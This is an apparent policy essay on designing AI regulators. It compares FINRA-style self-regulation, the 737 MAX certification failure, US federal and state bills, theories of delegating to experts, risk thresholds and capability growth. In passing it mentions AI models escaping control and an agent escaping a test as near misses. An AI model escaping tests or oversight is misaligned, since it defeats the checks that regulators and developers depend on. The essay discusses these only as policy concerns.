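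American courts have become more receptive to that argument. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that gave horse racing's SRO its authority because the government could not change the SRO's rules, and Congress had to give the government that power. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. Courts are more likely to find that Congress gave a private regulator too much power when the regulator can act more freely without the government.

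The body could also lose its protection by becoming too much like part of the government. The board that oversees company auditors is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and struck down the rule protecting them from dismissal. In 2021 the SEC removed the board's chairman. Thomas avoids this by giving the supervisor only a veto over new governors. His first board is more vulnerable, because the law would have to name its independent members or create a selection committee that includes the supervisor.

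A supervisor can also take work back. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of an SRO-run database that records trading across American stock markets. It cited cost overruns and poor governance, and investors and firms had supported more SEC control, so the proposal was not politically motivated. Still, the SEC did not need a new law to make it.

Thomas is therefore right that a private board could recover some of the independence that agencies have lost, but mostly in investigating and drafting. The law could strengthen the board by guaranteeing its access to models, its income and its right to publish, but could not let it impose new standards against a president's wishes unless courts allowed private bodies far more power than they have recently.

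### FINRA's own record

A body protected from presidential control may still be controlled by the companies it regulates. Critics say this has happened to FINRA, despite its majority of public governors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to occasionally pay millions than to comply properly. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at the biggest firms.

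FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn investors, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting reviewed public records of complaints and disciplinary cases and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but Kahn reports nothing that would justify FINRA labeling no firms.

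The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises a concern about "composition drift", in which a board keeps its public majority on paper while its public governors acquire interests that bring them closer to the industry. It also compares industry funding of the body with the way credit-rating agencies were funded. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own products, and many top-rated products turned out to be bad.

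None of this shows that a government regulator would have been stricter. The SEC, a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's huge investment fraud for more than a decade despite repeated warnings. A fair test would compare FINRA with a publicly funded regulator doing the same job, but the United States has no such regulator for brokers.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation shows a more serious risk of relying on a company's own experts. The FAA certifies new aircraft but lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays and manages its employees who do this work, though they are supposed to put the FAA's interests first while doing it.

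Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and a review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it properly. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems without passing them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

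FINRA employs its own examiners, and testers employed by an AI body would likewise be more independent of developers than the FAA's delegates were of manufacturers. But Thomas also wants each developer to appoint "safety officers", who would sign off on tests under a licence from the SRO while remaining on the developer's payroll, which would put them in much the same position as Boeing's delegates. They could lose their licence for approving a dangerous model, and a direct line to the SRO's board would let them bypass their managers. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegate and banned manufacturers from interfering with delegates' work. An AI law could include similar rules from the start.

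The 737 MAX crashes also weaken the case for modeling an AI regulator on the FAA instead of FINRA. The FAA was a government agency with full power to ground aircraft, yet it depended on Boeing to tell it what the software did. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to stop delegating certification work to manufacturers. An AI agency that could not pay for its own experts would soon have to depend on AI companies in the same way.

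### What defenders reply

Thomas accepts that an industry might capture a self-regulatory organization (SRO) but argues that the members would watch one another. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so somebody will usually want it enforced. This mutual monitoring works best when one company cheats and the rest comply, and it fails when they all want the same thing, such as easier tests or less testing of models used only internally.

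His better argument is that SROs have more freedom over money and speed. Congress could in theory let a government agency pay $1 million salaries and skip the usual rulemaking procedures, but it has never let a regulator do both, and it has repeatedly let SROs hire and spend as they like. Kahn reaches a similar conclusion less enthusiastically, doubting that FINRA is the best model but thinking it may be the closest thing available under Trump.

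Other writers would give an SRO a smaller job. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against rules that entrench a few established companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' writers would have people paid entirely with non-industry money define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems a better defence than adding public governors, because the industry would not fund the decision that matters most to it. However, it would require a neutral source of funds, and one attraction of an SRO was that it would not need public money.

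An AI standards body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a difficulty FINRA never had. If intelligence agencies took charge of protecting it, the public might learn little of what the body found.

### Other federal plans

Most of the competing plans also rely on private testers, but they leave the power to stop a model with the government. Under the draft bill Anthropic shared with members of Congress, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review the largest developers. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

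The government could then halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no reported incident has caused harm on that scale. Because the bill concerns future risk, the government would not have to wait for a disaster, but July's attack on Hugging Face might well have fallen below the threshold. Going to court would also be much slower than acting through the agency Amodei wanted in July, though it would be harder to use against a company for political reasons because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge.

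Under Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the biggest developers every six months. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Such an order would be quicker than going to court, but the secretary answers to the president. Trahan is now revising the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

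Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, would go further and require every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. A new authority would charter smaller companies, while those worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that her framework is not yet a bill and does not define an AI company. Votes on individual companies would also risk political fights like the one that ended the Second Bank of the United States.

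| Plan | Who tests or audits | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, with federal laboratories | The body, once passing its tests is compulsory |
| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's staff | The SRO before release, the supervisor afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
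| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary |
| Jayapal's charters | Government facilities and certified non-profits | A federal authority and its inspectors |

A bill in Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would instead ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI work until a new safety agency exists.

### State laws on outside auditors

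Several states have already passed laws on outside auditors. Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, creates a pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Under California's SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organisations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 does require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors need only be competent and financially independent of the developers, and the law names no authority to decide who qualifies.

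Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how auditors could still end up working on the developers' terms. Companies usually decide who may test a model, for how long, and what the testers may publish. The few people with the right skills also tend to know developers' staff socially and to share their views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues want a separate authority to settle disputes over access. They would also let an auditor report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which would gain from the broader audits they recommend, but these safeguards would make sense even for a narrow audit of catastrophic risks.

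The state laws do not depend on who runs a federal agency, so in that respect they are better protected from a president than an SRO would be. Congress could still override them. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, while Trahan's revision would leave stricter ones in force.

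## Whether the conditions for delegating to experts hold for AI safety

The American plans differ mostly over who would control an AI standards body. A prior question is whether elected politicians should delegate these decisions to experts at all. Economists and political theorists have proposed conditions for when they should, and some parts of AI safety meet those conditions much better than others.

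### When officials should decide

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares an elected politician with an appointed official doing the same job. The public sees only the result, which depends on ability plus effort. The politician needs to do just well enough to win re-election, while the official wants to look as able as possible to professional peers and future employers, and so gains from every improvement. Officials therefore have an advantage in difficult technical jobs, where ability varies widely. This variation makes officials work harder, but it discourages politicians because their re-election then depends less on effort.

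Redistribution is less straightforward. A politician who has to divide a cake among three voters gives half to each of two and nothing to the third, because two votes are enough to win. An official told to be fair would give each voter a third. Voters who don't know which group they will end up in should prefer the official, but only if someone can define "fair" in advance.

In a longer working paper of the same name, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) also favour delegating to officials where governments struggle to keep their promises and where powerful interest groups have a lot at stake. They favour politicians where the losers need compensation or where the public may change its mind, as Americans did about foreign policy after September 2001. They also predict that politicians will willingly delegate risky tasks so that somebody else gets the blame. A legislature's eagerness to let experts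 approve AI models would therefore be poor evidence that experts should make those decisions.

The tests that Paul Tucker applies to central banks come from a list of seven in *Unelected Power*, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. In short, a legislature should delegate to an independent agency only if:

1. it can specify the goal;
2. the public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
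3. politicians would have trouble sticking to the policy themselves;
4. the agency's tools will probably work, and outside experts can judge them;
5. the agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and loses, or shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency and the whole arrangement;
7. society can reward officials with esteem for keeping to the goal.

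Expertise alone is not enough to justify delegating decisions, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians, as Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*. In his view, the main reason to make an agency independent is that people will then believe it will keep to the policy.

The two theories differ on monitoring. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, poor monitoring makes both politicians and officials work less hard, so it is no reason to prefer politicians. But Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, argues that "ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all". His objection matters more for AI, because voters can remove a politician on a general impression of failure but can't do that to an independent official.

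### Three tasks

The table applies the main conditions to three tasks that an AI body might take on.

| Condition | Assessing evidence | Setting a risk threshold | Approving a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the result | Partly | Disputed | Disputed, even with a clear threshold |
| Public preferences are settled | Hardly matters | Fails | Depends on the threshold |
| Politicians would struggle to keep a promise | Weak | Holds | Holds |
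| The task is mainly technical | Holds | Fails | Mostly holds |
| No big choices about who gains and loses | Mostly holds | Fails | Disputed |

Assessing evidence easily meets the conditions for delegation, because politicians still make the decisions. But they may want to suppress an awkward finding, as the American government did when it stopped its testing centre from publishing. A protected right to publish is therefore more important for an assessment body than power.

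Governments that set risk thresholds for AI face a commitment problem much like the one they face with inflation. A government gains by promising to block dangerous models, but may later gain by letting one through when a domestic company would otherwise fall behind a foreign rival. However, the public has not settled how much risk to accept. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. A legislature should make that choice, because a strict threshold costs companies and users money, while a loose one puts people at risk who may never use the model.

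Companies currently make many of the decisions about how much AI risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds* reads California's SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, which leaves the level to the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If two rival models would help an attacker equally, one could argue that neither uniquely enables the attack, so both could fall below the threshold.

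A legislature also has to understand what it delegates. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain the concepts behind an interest-rate formula, but thinks they could explain an inflation target. Similarly, a legislator could explain a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster much more easily than a score on a biology test. This is another reason for the legislature to set the limit and give an AI body only instrument independence.

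Approving a release means applying such a limit to one model. The commitment problem is worst here, because the company has already spent heavily on a finished product. The powerful interests involved also strengthen Alesina and Tabellini's case for using officials. But each decision affects a named company. Tucker thinks independent agencies should not impose ruinous fines, and blocking a company's main product could cost it more than a fine. The company should at least get written reasons and be able to appeal to a court.

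Both theories also rely on officials caring about their professional reputation. A central banker's peers mostly admire low inflation, but many of an AI tester's peers work for the companies being tested, which also offer the best-paid jobs. The tester may therefore gain more by seeming reasonable to developers than by enforcing the limit. Lawmakers could bar testers from joining a developer for some years after they leave, though this would make recruitment even harder.

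Checking the regulator's results is harder still. Suppose one regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another carelessly lets it reach 1 in 1,000. Over 20 years, the careful regulator has a 99.8% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the careless one 98%. Their records would very probably be identical, whereas a central bank that misses its inflation target finds out within months.

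Preventing financial crises is a closer comparison to AI safety, since success is also hard to measure. Money and Banking notes that much of the evidence is confidential to individual firms, but still supports the Federal Reserve's independence in this work because the commitment problem is so serious. An AI regulator could make the same case for its own independence, but would have to let outsiders check its reasoning as well as its results. Wilkins wants central banks to submit to independent reviews and publish the lessons. An AI regulator could do this after every near miss, such as an agent escaping a test, since near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

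### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model if the yearly chance that it causes a billion dollars of harm exceeds 1 in 10,000. One expert group estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000,000, one hundredth of the limit, and another estimates it at 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

The thousandfold gap between the estimates is a scientific dispute. The groups can look for its source by splitting the estimate into steps, as American engineers did for nuclear reactors in a 1975 safety study. If the danger is a cyberattack, their estimates might look like this:

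| Step | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the model supplies what the attackers lack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the attack then does a billion dollars of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Yearly chance of the harm (the three multiplied)** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 1,000** |

Testers could largely settle how much the model helps by giving it to one set of hackers and only ordinary tools to another. If the model supplied the missing help 1 time in 100, the higher estimate would fall to 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit, and both groups would allow the release. If it did so 1 time in 10, the lower estimate would rise only to 1 in 100,000, and the groups would still disagree. The number of attempts and the damage they would do are harder to study because such attacks are rare.

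Splitting the estimate also works less well for AI than for reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, although experts disagree on what those are. The two groups might therefore have left out different attacks.

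No experiment can show what limit on risk is right, and other industries have chosen different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. In aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI legislators can't simply copy these numbers, because they apply to different harms and units of activity.

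Legislators would also have to decide what the limit covers. If it applies to each model separately, ten models that just meet it could together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Legislators would also need to choose the baseline against which risk is measured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that many developers count only the risk their model adds, but use different baselines. A developer could describe a dangerous model as adding almost no risk because a similar one is already available.

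*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes comparing companies' limits on misuse by expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. This also involves a judgement, because it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a billion dollars as equal to a 1 in 10 million chance of losing a trillion. Both have an expected harm of $100,000, but people may reasonably worry more about the trillion-dollar loss, from which a country might not recover.

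While the two groups still disagree, what happens to the model depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the model is within the limit, the higher estimate may be enough to block it. If the regulator has to show that the model exceeds the limit, the lower estimate may be enough to let it through. The earlier disagreement over whether governments need proof of danger or developers need proof of safety is about this choice.

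Averaging the two estimates isn't neutral, because the choice of average can determine whether the model is released. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is too high to allow the release. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the estimates' product, which is about 1 in 32,000 and low enough to allow it. With an ordinary weighted average, a regulator who gave the higher estimate more than about a 10% chance of being right would have to block the model. The legislature should state who bears the burden of proof and how to treat conflicting estimates. Otherwise an expert committee could decide the most important political question through what appears to be only a statistical choice.

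Even if scientists agreed completely about AI safety, political disagreement would remain. Velasco and colleagues describe how scientists came to agree that approved genetically modified crops were no riskier to health than ordinary ones. Much of the public debate then moved to ethics and economics.

### Eightfold growth between yearly reports

An estimate of a model's risk goes out of date quickly. METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, uses METR's data to estimate that the length of software tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Anthropic's Mythos Preview included.

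A doubling every four months means three doublings a year, or eightfold growth. If models can reliably do one-hour tasks when one yearly report comes out, their successors could reliably do eight-hour tasks by the next. The calculation is sensitive to the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for its own cybersecurity tasks, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

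| Time between reports | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times |

A report is also out of date when it appears. If the authors stop collecting evidence three months before publication, that evidence will be 15 months old when the next report comes out. At the faster rate, task length would have grown about 13-fold in that time.

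These figures are rough. AISI's cybersecurity estimates relied on only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI could not tell whether the latest models had started a faster trend. An eightfold increase in task length also does not make a model eight times as dangerous. In the cyberattack example, the increase would mainly affect the chance that the model gives attackers what they lack, and better defences might reduce the damage.

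Still, a yearly report is too slow to support decisions about individual releases. Velasco and colleagues call for faster reporting on AI, and both international assessments already publish updates between their main reports. An expert body could also date each finding separately, so that it could revise the section on cyberattacks without reopening the one on jobs. But the Carnegie Endowment warns that including more people slows an assessment, so faster reporting means fewer people can take part. It recommends several complementary efforts. One sensible division would be a yearly report with wide participation and frequent updates from a small group.

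Legislators could also make rules expire. A requirement to pass a test might lapse after six months unless the expert body renewed it, so companies would not keep preparing for a test that was no longer useful. But then anyone who could stop the body from working could also end the rules. The American vaccine committee has had too few members to vote since March. If its recommendations had needed renewal every six months, they would have lapsed without anyone repealing them.

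Letting permissions expire is usually safer. A developer might receive approval for six months, then have to pass the current tests to keep selling the model. If the expert body stopped working, developers would have a strong reason to press the government to restore it. A government could abuse this by leaving the body idle to hurt a company it disliked, so the law would need to let a court extend the approval. Expiry would also do little to control a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

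The legal limit on risk should last longer than the tests. If politicians had to renew it every year, companies would have little reason to believe it would survive, and delegation would not solve the commitment problem.

### Too little agreement to report

One objection to an expert panel on AI is that researchers disagree too much to tell governments anything useful. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, accepts that the disagreement is immense but thinks researchers could reduce it. He considers the International AI Safety Report good at summarising evidence, but when he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he found nobody responsible for building a consensus about that evidence. He proposes giving this job to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

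Bommasani would start with a year-round working group, a special category of papers, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after. The topics would be fairly technical, such as which tests to trust and how to decide which models a law should cover. Researchers disagree even about the second question. Some support thresholds based on computing power, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures.

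He replies that climate scientists also disagreed at first, and that researchers who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. His point about measurement is more convincing than the comparison with climate. Climate scientists could check their models against long temperature records, whereas some of the biggest disagreements about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet.

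The industry also supplies many of NeurIPS's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to someone else, whereas a large part of the conference has a conflict over which AI models to regulate.

An expert body can still be useful without consensus. In the cyberattack example, a minister would learn more from both estimates and the steps where they differ than from a single agreed number. This matters most for extreme risks, where, as Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most.

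### False authority

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market American think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a panel would produce too much agreement. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published after the 2023 summit, argues that the IPCC exaggerates risks, encourages groupthink and lets governments fill author teams with like-minded scientists. CEI senior fellow James Broughel adds in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that official panels press scientists to accept "artificial consensuses" and marginalise sceptics. CEI also worries that a panel might move from assessing models to approving them before release, and that this would slow innovation.

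The IPCC has understated some dangers, such as sea-level rise, so its record does not support a simple charge of exaggeration. CEI's complaint about selection would apply more directly to the UN's AI panel, because governments vote on that panel's members but only nominate the IPCC's authors.

The groupthink charge is more serious because the UN panel's preliminary report did not show who disagreed or why. The panel could ask members for separate estimates before they discuss a subject, then publish the range and any dissenting opinions. That wouldn't stop governments from choosing similar people, so the panel should also invite criticism from outsiders.

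A panel would also gain false authority if it called a model "safe" without stating the risk limit it had used. In the example, both groups could agree that the yearly risk was 1 in 20,000 while some citizens still found that intolerable. An expert body can avoid this by reporting the probability and letting whoever set the limit decide whether to call the model safe.

CEI is right that assessment can lead to approval. Demis Hassabis's plan, for example, would begin with voluntary tests and later make them compulsory. But a panel like the one Suleyman and Schmidt proposed would have no power to make tests compulsory. A legislature would have to do that openly, and could give the approval work to a different body. The harm to innovation depends on where the legislature sets the limit, so it is a stronger reason to oppose a strict limit than to oppose assessing the risk.

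### Evidence that developers control

An expert body needs good evidence, and AI companies hold much of it. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a strict preference for peer-reviewed research would exclude the companies' most current information. Bommasani gives the example of how people use AI models, which outsiders still know very little about even though researchers submit tens of thousands of papers a year to NeurIPS alone.

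The two groups in the cyberattack example would face this problem at nearly every step. The developer can see whether users are asking for help with attacks, and it has the version of the model without safeguards. If it gives the two groups only the reassuring results, even honest experts will underestimate the risk.

Relaxing the peer-review rule helps a little. According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report may use unreviewed work that is judged original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. This lets the report include recent research, but not results that a company keeps to itself. An expert body could also read confidential material under secure conditions and publish only its conclusions. Outsiders would then have to trust those conclusions, so a second group of experts should be able to see the same material.

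The burden of proof affects how much companies disclose. If a regulator has to prove that a model is too dangerous, the developer benefits from withholding evidence. If the developer has to show that the model is within the limit, missing evidence counts against it, as it does for drug companies. This gives legislators a practical reason to put the burden on developers of the most capable models. Meeting that burden would still be expensive for small companies. A developer could also choose which tests to report, so the regulator should select at least some of the tests and run them itself.
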